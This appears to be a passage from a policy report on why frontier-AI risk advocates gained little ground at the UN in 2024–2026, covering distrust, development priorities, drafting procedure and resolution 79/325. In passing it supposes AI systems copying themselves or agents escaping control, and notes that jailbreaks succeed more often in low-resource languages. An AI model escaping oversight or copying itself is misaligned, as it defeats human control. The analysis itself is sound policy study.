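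In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab come closer to an argument about priorities. They point out that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms under discussion long before the Dialogue began. They want the UN to separate these harms from issues that still need deliberation, and to base expectations of companies and governments on the documented harms. Loss of control would presumably be among the issues that need deliberation, so it would have to wait.

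Aneja and Gupta do not call frontier risk a distraction. They criticise the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel for saying too little about frontier companies' role in building "increasingly powerful and potentially harmful systems". They ask for mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, which is close to what the advocates want.

The Security Council guests who most openly played down the risk of catastrophe, LeCun in 2024 and Delangue in 2026, came from technology companies and did not speak for developing countries. Many developing countries and groups that campaign for them think present harms matter more, but they mostly express this by talking about those harms and rarely attack people who focus on other risks.

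### The grievance about exclusion

A country that had no part in the earlier discussions is more likely to hold all three suspicions. The Advisory Body found that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's 193 members, were in none of the seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Two of the seven, the declarations from the first two AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, dealt most directly with frontier AI.

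The figure partly reflects membership of groups formed long before AI was a concern, because the Advisory Body also counted statements by the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and a country cannot simply join the G7. A diplomat from one of the 118 countries might answer that being left out of such groups is the problem. The Bletchley summit was somewhat more open than the figure suggests, since Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria took part.

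In September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must be more than "mere users" of technologies that others design. They should not simply receive standards that they had little part in creating, she said, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Developing countries could raise the same objection to a standard for testing frontier models, even a technically excellent one.

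Okolo and Raji describe how the exclusion sustains itself. Countries with money and computing power attract the researchers, the researchers build the leading systems, and the countries that host them get more say over the rules. They report that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. A ministry in a country where most people are offline is unlikely to have a specialist in model evaluations to send to Geneva.

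The people who worried about catastrophic risk had also neglected developing countries. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, observed that most research on governing such risks focused on the United States, China and Europe. They gave the example of Open Philanthropy, which they called by far the leading funder in the field. In one hiring round for AI governance posts, it preferred candidates who specialised in American, EU, British or Chinese policy. This was understandable, because most of the companies and regulators were in those places, but it did not help the field learn how the Group of 77 negotiates.

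### Who convened the meetings and who spoke at them

The early AI summits probably deepened developing countries' distrust. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the first three, and no developing country hosted one until the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Guterres spoke there just after Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and said that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

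The Security Council's meetings followed the same pattern, with Britain, the United States, South Korea and France convening the four main ones. France's position in 2026 was especially easy to doubt. The day before its foreign minister chaired the meeting on frontier risk, President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that a global race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. According to Xinhua, he also argued that every region should develop its own computing power and models. Many developing countries would have welcomed that argument, but a delegate could still fairly wonder whether France wanted to slow the leaders in the race or catch up with them.

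The speakers had also changed. In September 2025 the briefers were Guterres and two academics, Bengio and Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A year later, three of the four invited experts ran AI companies. Amodei warned of a risk to humanity and, in the same speech, described a discovery by Anthropic that he said might lead to new gene therapies. He may well have been right about both, but a listener who already suspected a sales pitch would have noticed that he presented them together.

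Altman seemed to expect the objection. He told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters. Russia's representative wanted talks on AI to be intergovernmental, as 尚 and 谭 reported, and such talks would exclude the companies.

It is less clear whether the executives' presence lost the advocates any support. Dar at least warned about corporate influence when he told the meeting that decisions on managing AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". But the press accounts of his speech and Wagner's contain no complaint about the executives. Executives also appear at events that are mainly about development, as Pichai did in New Delhi, and developing countries do not seem to reject capacity-building for that reason.

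### Support for limits on frontier AI

Developing countries did not all see frontier risk as a Western concern. Even Dar, in the same speech in which he warned about gatekeeping, said that humans must stay in control of AI and limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. Few governments from any region had gone that far at the UN. He also argued that everyone should have a say in managing the risks of uncontrolled AI because everyone would bear them.

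Pakistan had raised the issue of control earlier, in a disarmament debate, when its delegation asked whether humans would continue to hold the "off switch" as AI reached the battlefield (*Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, Pakistan's mission to the UN in Geneva). By September 2026, Dar was applying a similar idea to AI development in general.

Other governments also combined the two concerns. India told the Security Council in 2025 that AI governance should address risks and make the benefits accessible to all (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed what Chatham House calls "minimum viable interoperability" between national rules by 2027. Chatham House suggests countries could achieve this through shared terminology, comparable risk classifications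 and compatible incident reporting. This overlaps with what Bengio asked the Council for, though Costa Rica's aim was to make different national systems work together.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced growing concern about increasingly powerful AI after several safety breaches. Kenya and South Africa were among the signatories of that month's call for control of frontier models, and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in November. These countries are a minority of the developing world, and "growing concern" could mean many things, but there are too many of them to dismiss as exceptions to a common position.

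Civil society was divided in the same way. The Global Digital Justice Forum, the coalition that complained of a pro-industry approach, also cited the finding of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, that evidence of harm from AI was growing rapidly. The Forum asked the Dialogue to adopt a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Such an approach generally lets regulators restrict a technology before they have proof that it causes serious harm, which would suit a risk like loss of control. But the Forum applied the idea to AI in general and did not single out catastrophic risks.

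The Forum also wanted the UN to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate negotiations. It means that all countries share a problem, but those that did most to cause it should do most to fix it. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would put the heaviest duties on the United States and China. The advocates could accept this without giving up much. They might find it harder to accept the Forum's request for public money to build AI research centres in developing countries, since some advocates would prefer the technology to spread more slowly.

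Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter a good deal to the governance of catastrophic risk. Their paper is mainly about these countries' influence, not whether they have more to lose than others. Some of them could host the supercomputers or data centres that train dangerous models. Some supply the workers who rate AI systems' answers so that developers can train models to behave as people want. Their programmers could also adapt powerful open models in dangerous ways. Developing countries have also often shaped international rules by agreeing on a shared narrative about what the rules are for.

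This last argument can also work against the advocates. The paper gives two examples of such stories, that moving to low-carbon energy would hinder economic growth and that public health matters more than intellectual property. It then raises the question of what would happen if developing countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. By 2026, the World Bank had said that AI could deliver a century of development in a decade if countries closed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and the IMF had estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. A government that believes these figures has a good reason to oppose a slowdown, even without distrusting anyone's motives.

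### Whether distrust blocked any wording

Distrust could have led delegations to reject a sentence about catastrophic risk, or to make no effort to get one included. Good evidence of a rejection would be a draft containing such a sentence, a later draft without it, and an account of who objected. The public record does not provide this evidence for either 2024 AI resolution or for the 2025 resolution that set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

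The American delegate mentioned existential challenges, but the resolution of March 2024 does not, and it is hard to tell whether distrust was the reason. Developing countries may have objected to the phrase, or the American drafters may have expected them to and left it out. Distrust would explain either case. It would not explain the omission if the drafters never wanted the phrase in a text that they hoped everyone would support. The possibility that they anticipated an objection is hard to disprove, because an anticipated objection leaves no trace, and this is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

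The Co-Chairs' Summary of July 2026 is better evidence, because its points of convergence left out loss of control even though no delegation could block a sentence. The co-chairs, who represented El Salvador and Estonia, received more than half of their written suggestions from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. If most of those suggestions were about access and present harms, the co-chairs could have left out catastrophe without any hostility towards the people who raised it. The omission therefore suggests low enthusiasm more than obstruction, at least in Geneva.

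Distrust also does not readily explain why frontier AI was kept out of UN texts. Dar wanted universal forums under UN auspices to decide how to manage the risks. Lula complained that companies were bypassing the UN, and the Forum wanted binding standards. The critics quoted most often for their suspicion of Western governments and companies therefore wanted more international governance, as the advocates did. They were disputing who would write the rules and who would get the technology.

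So distrust probably did more to deprive the advocates of allies than to keep particular sentences out of the texts. It would be easier to tell whether distrust explains the objections if a developing country itself proposed a sentence on loss of control, together with a commitment on access to computing power. If others in the Group of 77 still objected, their reason would have to be something other than the proposer's nationality.

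## Development and human rights as the UN's first priorities

A government could trust the advocates completely and still put little effort into their agenda. Its diplomats can ask for only so much in a negotiation, and most UN members need electricity, internet connections and trained people more urgently than a rule about models that only a few foreign companies can build. On this second explanation, nobody had to oppose the advocates for them to win little ground. Other subjects came first, and the UN had the staff, habits and agreed language to deal with them.

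### What a government can bring home

The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 aims, such as ending extreme poverty, that UN members adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. None of them mentions AI, but the last covers technology transfer and capacity-building, so a diplomat who wants either for AI can reuse wording that every government has already accepted. There is much less agreed wording to draw on for a sentence about loss of control.

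The UN's agencies reinforce this focus on development and human rights. The secretariat of the Global Dialogue included the International Telecommunication Union, which works on connectivity, and UNESCO, which works on education and culture. No UN agency works mainly on the safety of frontier models.

The Group of 77 (2026) told the Geneva meeting that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, used almost the same words. The Group wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The Group also endorsed safe AI and human oversight, but said countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice.

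A lower chance of catastrophe is harder for a minister to show voters than most development benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty halved the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 1% to 0.5%. In 99 years out of 100 there would have been no such pandemic anyway, so the minister who negotiated it would almost never have a visible result. If she negotiated for a computing centre instead, she could open it before the next election. The treaty would also protect countries that did nothing to bring it about, which gives each government a reason to leave the work to others.

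That doesn't make the treaty less valuable. If the pandemic would kill 1% of a country of 50 million people, halving the risk would save 2,500 lives a year there on average, which is more than many health programmes manage. But a government would have to believe the figures first, and nobody has reliable figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### China's capacity-building project

China saw the diplomatic value of this demand early. More than 140 countries co-sponsored resolution 78/311, its capacity-building resolution of July 2024, more than had backed the American resolution in March. To co-sponsor a resolution, a delegation only has to add its country's name to the draft, and this draft contained little to object to. Poor countries could hope for help, and rich ones could promise it without naming a sum. Even the United States supported it. The resolution also served China's own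 interests because it called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, and American export controls had kept the best chips from Chinese companies since 2022.

China kept the coalition active afterwards. In December 2024 it joined Zambia in launching a Group of Friends for AI capacity-building, an informal group of countries that promote the subject at the UN. In July 2025 its ambassador spoke for more than 70 countries at the Human Rights Council and called for more technical assistance and capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025). A year later another Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, asked the Global Dialogue to focus on capacity-building, with the UN as the main channel, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

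The advocates had no comparable coalition. Only 20 countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, although a leader's signature on a public appeal means more than a name on a draft resolution. China's support also shrank when it asked for a larger commitment. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and hopes to base in Shanghai. That is about a fifth of the number that had sponsored the resolution.

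Capacity-building attracts sponsors partly because it commits them to so little. Sponsoring a sentence that recognised catastrophic risk would have committed them to just as little, but they would have gained nothing from it. Meanwhile, the United States was also recruiting partners with promises of growth. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined it in a statement on AI opportunity in June 2026.

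### What the 2026 submissions put first

According to IISD, the UN invited governments, organisations and individuals to send written views before the first Global Dialogue, with a deadline of 30 April 2026. The United Nations (2026) reports that it received more than 1,500 submissions, from every regional group. On the Dialogue's opening day, IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The article reads much like a UN press release.

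This looks like strong support for the second explanation, since only governments can adopt a UN resolution, but respondents did not have to rank their priorities. Question 9 of the questionnaire, reproduced in the submission by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the seven themes from resolution 79/325 and asked which reflected the respondent's "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could select up to four, so "first" probably means that more members of a group chose that theme than any other.

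A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. Neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues give percentages, so safety could have come a close second among governments or a distant fifth. Respondents were also choosing what they themselves wanted to work on. A ministry in a country with no frontier developer might fear a catastrophe and still choose capacity-building, because that is work it can do.

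The list contained no option for catastrophic risk, and the closest was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Another question let respondents name issues the themes had missed, so anyone worried about loss of control could write it in. The OECD replied that the theme covering AI's social, economic and technical implications would capture most potential issues.

### What "safety" meant in Geneva

Safety scored high, but people often meant something different by it than the advocates did, so the score was not necessarily good news for them. The United Nations had put safe AI in the same discussion as the interoperability of national rules. At the opening, Guterres said that any future agreement must prioritise safety, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He wanted to protect children from manipulation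 and abuse.

Five civil society coalitions gave safety an even wider meaning in their joint account of the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Under "safety", they asked for minimum standards for how well medical and judicial systems work for different groups of people, ways to check where a picture came from, and assessments of AI's effects on women. They called sexual deepfakes "safety failures in their own right".

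Child protection did especially well because parents in every country worry about it, the victims are identifiable, and no delegation wants to argue against it. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, singled it out among the recurring themes in the Co-Chairs' Summary. The co-chairs did not publish the summary until 8 September, so they could have changed its emphasis after the attack on Hugging Face, but they may have seen their job as reporting what people had said in July.

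The wider meaning of safety sometimes overlaps with the advocates' concerns. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, 180 people attended a follow-up event in Geneva, which the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises. In one session, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI complained that safety research had concentrated on what frontier models can do and neglected the conditions in which people use them. One of its examples was that models are much easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules, in languages with little training data. This weakness could harm a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide in Hausa, and it might also let a would-be bioterrorist get help by switching languages.

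### Red lines drawn from human rights law

Human rights, which the UN has promoted since 1945, often have different supporters from the development agenda. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared the statements that governments made to the Geneva Dialogue. The Group of 77 did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either, while the EU and Australia did. Uruguay, which had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself.

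The scholars may make the Group sound more indifferent to human rights than it is. On 13 May, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for AI that respects human rights and for human oversight wherever AI directly affects people's rights. But rights did not unite the Group as they did the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that works for internet freedom. In July, the Coalition's members called for AI governance based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

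Rights organisations also wanted "red lines", a phrase they used before the Global Call for AI Red Lines did. European groups used it in early 2021 when they campaigned for prohibitions in the EU's AI law. In April 2026 Global Partners Digital (2026) and five other organisations listed red lines for unacceptable uses first among their priorities for the Dialogue. The Global South Alliance likewise said agreed definitions of red lines would be a critical outcome.

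Human rights lawyers propose red lines against uses of AI that interfere with a right governments already recognise, such as privacy, and that could never be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Using police cameras to identify everyone who walks through a city would probably fail that test, so they want it banned. Frontier AI advocates usually propose red lines against things a system might do, such as copying itself to another computer, which they want to prevent before anyone has suffered. The lawyers' bans would often restrict a government's own police or welfare agency, while the advocates' bans would mainly restrict a few developers.

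Human rights lawyers have some advantages at the UN because the law already exists, a UN office monitors compliance with it, and victims can describe what happened to them. The right to life could in principle also support rules against an engineered pandemic, but rights organisations mostly concentrated on abuses that governments and companies were already committing.

In the civil society read-out, the five coalitions asked the co-chairs to name cases where a ban or moratorium had clear or growing support. Their list included biometric mass surveillance, manipulative design, social scoring (where an authority or company rates people's behaviour and treats those with low scores worse), and AI that enables lethal force or makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control. The last item was AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

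This last item is close to Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, but it goes further in one respect because it would also prohibit the systems themselves. Applying it would require measuring how much more a person could do with a given model than without it. That means testing models before release, which the advocates also demand.

The list did not include loss of control or recursive self-improvement, though the coalitions said it was only illustrative. At the follow-up event on 8 July, participants did press for obligations on developers concerning "controllability", according to the Global Network Initiative. Those in the session on red lines also told policymakers to act on the harms that rights groups had documented and not wait for scientific consensus. Frontier risk advocates would welcome much of this, but only 19 of the 180 people at the event represented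 governments, so the agreement was mostly among campaigners.

The rights organisations did not get their red lines into the co-chairs' areas of convergence either. Existing law and decades of UN practice supported them, yet the co-chairs endorsed human rights only in general terms. So a rival group's takeover of the term does not fully explain why the advocates failed on red lines.

### Whether the agendas compete

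Meeting time was scarce. On 8 April the Group of 77 (2026) sent the co-chairs a long list of subjects that it thought the draft plan left out or covered too briefly. It wanted more on the Sustainable Development Goals, financing (including a Global Fund on AI), and data centres' use of energy and water. It also wanted to discuss jobs, the effects of sanctions, and uses of AI in farming, schools and hospitals. All of this, along with everyone else's requests, had to fit into two days. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours.

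The Group also asked the co-chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations were small. But the programme put the session on AI's opportunities and the one on bridging AI divides in the same two hours of the first afternoon. A one-person delegation had to miss one of them, and both topics mattered more to most developing countries than loss of control did.

Some rights organisations wanted to narrow the agenda further. Global Partners Digital's group asked for a tightly defined agenda built around areas of emerging consensus, and the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a "targeted agenda" based on international law. In the spring of 2026, loss of control would have been hard to include under either criterion.

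The need to make concessions limits what a delegation can get into a resolution more than space does, because negotiators can always add another paragraph. A delegation that insists on a sentence usually has to accept one that another delegation wants, and it may not think a mention of loss of control over AI is worth that concession.

Delegations that trade wording in negotiations can also trade safety commitments for capacity-building. The Group of 77 came close to naming its terms in May, when it said that talk of holding developers to account would mean little without practical steps to narrow the technology gaps between countries. It had in mind capacity-building, better access to finance and technology transfer on preferential terms. This works as an opening offer, though a delegate from a rich country could take it as a refusal to talk about safety.

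In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals that destroy it. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Governments could make a similar arrangement for AI. Rich countries could pay for developing countries to train regulators and test the models they import, and developing countries could in return support a common testing standard. The Group of 77 already wanted help for its members' regulators. It had also objected to standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement", and money for testing would answer much of that objection.

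The comparison with ozone is weak because most developing countries cannot build a frontier model. China and India could have wrecked the ozone treaty by making the banned chemicals in large quantities, so rich countries had a strong reason to pay them. In AI negotiations, most developing countries can offer their votes, and perhaps rules about which models companies may sell in their markets, but votes for a non-binding text are worth much less than a promise not to make a dangerous product. The finance under discussion at the UN was also voluntary. Norway could afford to contribute, but most of the advocates were scientists and campaigners with no computing power to give away.

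Providing computing power at the scale developing countries were asking for seems to pose little danger, though some advocates might worry that it would create more places to train dangerous models. Tanner and colleagues cite the Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A shared university cluster in Nairobi would be too small to train a rival to OpenAI's models.

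Governments have already accepted a mild version of such a package. In March 2024 they adopted a US-proposed resolution that presented safe AI as a means to sustainable development and included wording on both testing and help for developing countries. No government appears to have publicly offered money or computing power in exchange for wording on loss of control.

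## Consensus drafting and narrow mandates

A government that made such an offer would still have to get its sentence on loss of control through months of drafting in which any of 193 delegations could object. A third explanation for the advocates' poor results is that this procedure weakens strong wording on any subject, so theirs had little chance however good their arguments were. Even if the sentence survived, the UN's new AI bodies would have little power to act on it.

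### How the Assembly drafts a text on AI

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly pass most resolutions by a simple majority of the members voting yes or no, and requires two thirds for important questions. But resolutions on AI are not binding, so their value depends largely on how many governments support them, and delegations usually try for consensus first.

The Assembly's president typically appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They chair the talks and write the drafts. The co-facilitators for resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, were Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain.

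The two ambassadors consulted governments in January and February 2025 and then circulated an elements paper, a list of ideas rather than proposed wording. On 19 March they issued the first full text, called a zero draft. Delegations then went through the drafts and suggested changes in meetings called readings. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the zero draft and three of the next version. In a UN letter of 4 June 2025, the co-facilitators said their latest revision combined governments' edits with "bridging proposals", or compromises on points where delegations disagreed.

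Delegations save time by reusing agreed language. Weeks after the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024, Global Partners Digital (2024) urged the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact to draw on the resolution as "an important precedent". In 2025, the drafters of another UN digital text drew on the Compact in turn, rewriting a paragraph on AI capacity-building to use its exact words, according to CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*.

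Near the end of negotiations, the co-facilitators put the text under a silence procedure, treating it as agreed unless a delegation objects by a set deadline. The deadline can be short. On 17 July 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent every mission a new draft and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day. If a delegation "breaks silence", talks usually resume. Otherwise, the text goes to the full Assembly, where any member can still propose an amendment or ask for a vote.

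A sentence on catastrophic risk could disappear at any of these stages. The co-facilitators might leave it out of the zero draft because they expect objections. A delegation might ask to delete it during a reading, and the co-facilitators might replace it with something vaguer. One government could break silence over it, or a majority could vote to remove it on the floor. The early stages leave the least evidence, because outsiders can often see that a phrase has gone, but the published drafts do not show which delegation asked for the change.

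### An invented example with five delegations

In a hypothetical negotiation, five delegations are drafting one sentence about AI risk, whose strength is scored on a made-up scale from 0 to 10. A sentence of strength 1 notes that AI carries risks. At 3 it mentions accidents and misuse, at 5 it mentions severe harm from advanced systems, at 6 it names loss of control, and at 8 it asks states to test models for loss of control before release. Each delegation accepts any sentence up to its own limit, which is also a made-up number.

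| | Limit without a package | Limit with capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation A | 8 | 8 |
| Delegation B | 7 | 7 |
| Delegation C | 6 | 6 |
| Delegation D | 3 | 6 |
| Delegation E | 1 | 5 |
| **Strongest text by consensus** | **1** | **5** |
| **Strongest text by simple majority** | **6** | **6** |

The average limit is 5, but without a package, consensus produces a sentence of strength 1 because E objects to anything stronger. In a majority vote, A, B and C could pass a sentence of strength 6 by three votes to two.

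Suppose A, B and C offer money and training for capacity-building, and D and E accept stronger wording in return. The consensus result rises to 5, almost as high as the majority result, and nobody is outvoted. But the offer has to satisfy E, because the consensus result would stay at 1 if only D were won over.

Real negotiations are less strict than this. E might dislike a sentence but not want to be the only country holding up a popular resolution. It might also care more about another paragraph and save its objection for that. But a co-facilitator who already knows E's limit may write a sentence of strength 1 into the zero draft, so that a stronger one never appears.

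### The Global Digital Compact, April to September 2024

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The fifth objective in its zero draft, dated 1 April, was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". The draft of 15 May changed this to strengthening international governance, and the draft of 26 June to enhancing it. The UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) shows that by July the objective covered only AI. "Govern" is a stronger commitment than "enhance international governance", but these were changes to a heading, and the advocates lost little from them.

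The changes to the proposed bodies mattered more. According to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, the April text included a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and an annual global dialogue. In May the drafters replaced the dialogue with a contact group. The digital rights alliance AUDRi complained in *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* that this group would largely be a matter for governments.

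The May draft also had the panel contribute to common assessment methodologies, AI definitions and "mitigation measures". The June draft dropped these tasks and restored the dialogue with a lighter role, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*. This was probably the advocates' largest loss in the Compact. The panel's work on common assessment methods would have been a step towards the common testing they wanted, although the panel could not have required companies to take a test. Digital Watch's comparison does not identify who asked for the cut.

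Development concerns fared better in the same June draft. *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), an analysis of that revision, notes a new passage saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient, and predictable means of implementation". In UN documents, "means of implementation" usually refers to money, technology and training.

The co-facilitators put the July draft under silence procedure, and the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and others objected, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). These governments disagree about much of digital policy, so they were unlikely to all be objecting to the same provision.

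The co-facilitators tried again on 27 August. Surasky (2024) reports that several countries commented on more than 20 paragraphs, but only one, about restrictions on internet access, changed in the next text. The co-facilitators had apparently judged that most of the objectors would give way. When Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement that contains the Compact, 143 members voted not to consider it. A single objecting delegation therefore does not always have a veto, especially when few others support it.

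### Resolution 79/325, February to August 2025

The drafts of resolution 79/325 give a fuller record. The table follows the Panel's task and the agreement that governments might negotiate later.

| Version | The Panel's task | Later agreement on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assess capabilities and risks, scan the horizon, give early warnings | None specified |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assess capabilities and risks in "timely and adaptive outputs" | None specified |
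| First revision, 15 May | Assess risks from existing research | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Same, but "non-prescriptive" | Chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | Same | Separate Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | Negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

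The early warnings would have been especially useful for frontier AI, where a dangerous ability can appear between yearly reports. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) included them, but the zero draft 19 days later did not. Governments had discussed the elements paper once in between, before the formal readings began. The Panel kept the right to publish thematic briefs, which reduced the loss, and it used that right after the attack on Hugging Face.

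Business groups also wanted a narrow Panel. In its response to the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research (ICC, 2025). The next draft limited the Panel to existing research. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the zero draft had already described the annual report as a synthesis of research trends, and governments may have wanted a cheap panel anyway.

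Safety wording became stronger. The zero draft's list of the Dialogue's functions did not mention safety, but CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that by May the co-facilitators had added "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" and "robust human oversight". However, neither "catastrophic" nor "loss of control" appears in the elements paper, the zero draft or the second, third and fourth revisions, and CADE's detailed summary of the first revision mentions neither term. As far as the published drafts show, the text never contained a sentence on catastrophic risk, so none was deleted.

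The Group of 77 was more successful. In mid-June it said it could not support the current UN General Assembly draft and called for more help with developing countries' AI policies and laws, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). A week later the co-facilitators issued a revision that expanded the Dialogue's item on "capacity gaps" from two words to 41. It also added a paragraph on how UN agencies would support capacity-building, while the item on safe AI remained nine words long.

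The Group, which had well over 100 members, objected and was prepared to withhold its support. It got roughly what it asked for, and is the best example in these drafts of a bloc doing so. No government is known to have made its support depend on wording about catastrophic risk.

The co-facilitators kept changing their minds about the later agreement. Their May draft also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year, but CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the June version removed it. The separate resolution proposed later in June proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, which delegations had less than a day to consider, instead called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate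 a declaration".

The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) came with a fifth revision dated 1 August, so somebody had probably objected. The resolution the Assembly adopted replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the word "declaration". The published letters do not show which governments wanted these changes. Some groups outside government had argued against a negotiated outcome. The ICC worried that the Dialogue would get drawn into arguments over wording, and Global Partners Digital wanted it to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated.

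Advocates of frontier AI rules lost the chance of a declaration, which could have contained their first piece of agreed language, and of a standing body, which would have let them try again every six months. But the Group of 77 had to compromise too. When the Assembly adopted the text, Iraq's delegate said on the Group's behalf that it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the UN summary of the meeting.

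### What the new bodies cannot do

The limit to civilian AI became stricter during drafting. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The next version applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the July version extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. As a result, the Panel could study a company's AI agent that escaped control while testing software, but probably not an army's agent that escaped control during a cyberattack, even if both ran on the same model.

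Military AI goes mainly to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. Advocates who worry about both kinds of accident therefore have to persuade two sets of diplomats. The First Committee is also often divided. In 2025 it took recorded votes on 49 of the 63 texts it adopted, according to the UN (2025).

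The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive". Its experts can report that safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, but they cannot tell governments to require better ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar restriction, and governments also approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The advocates fared better than climate scientists in this respect, because Resolution 79/325 does not give governments that power over the AI panel. Governments can only comment in up to two Assembly meetings a year, so no delegation can strike out a sentence about loss of control.

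The Dialogue is weaker. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes it as a "non-negotiating format" and notes that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. It depends on voluntary contributions and on staff that UN agencies can spare. It meets for two days a year, which would not be enough time to negotiate a detailed testing standard even if its mandate allowed it.

The consultations for the 2027 session are a partial exception, since the co-chairs have to get governments to "agree on common understandings". Delegations may well disagree about how this differs from negotiating. The co-chairs must also take earlier summaries into account, and the 2026 summary did not include catastrophic risk among its areas of convergence. Advocates can contribute, because the co-chairs can draw on submissions from other stakeholders, but they will be asking for catastrophic risk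 to be added to those areas.

Narrow mandates only partly explain why the advocates made little progress, because governments chose those mandates. A Panel that could recommend policy would have helped the advocates, but governments refused to create one, and that refusal also needs explaining.

### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

If consensus were the main obstacle, the advocates should do better when the UN votes. One such vote came in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

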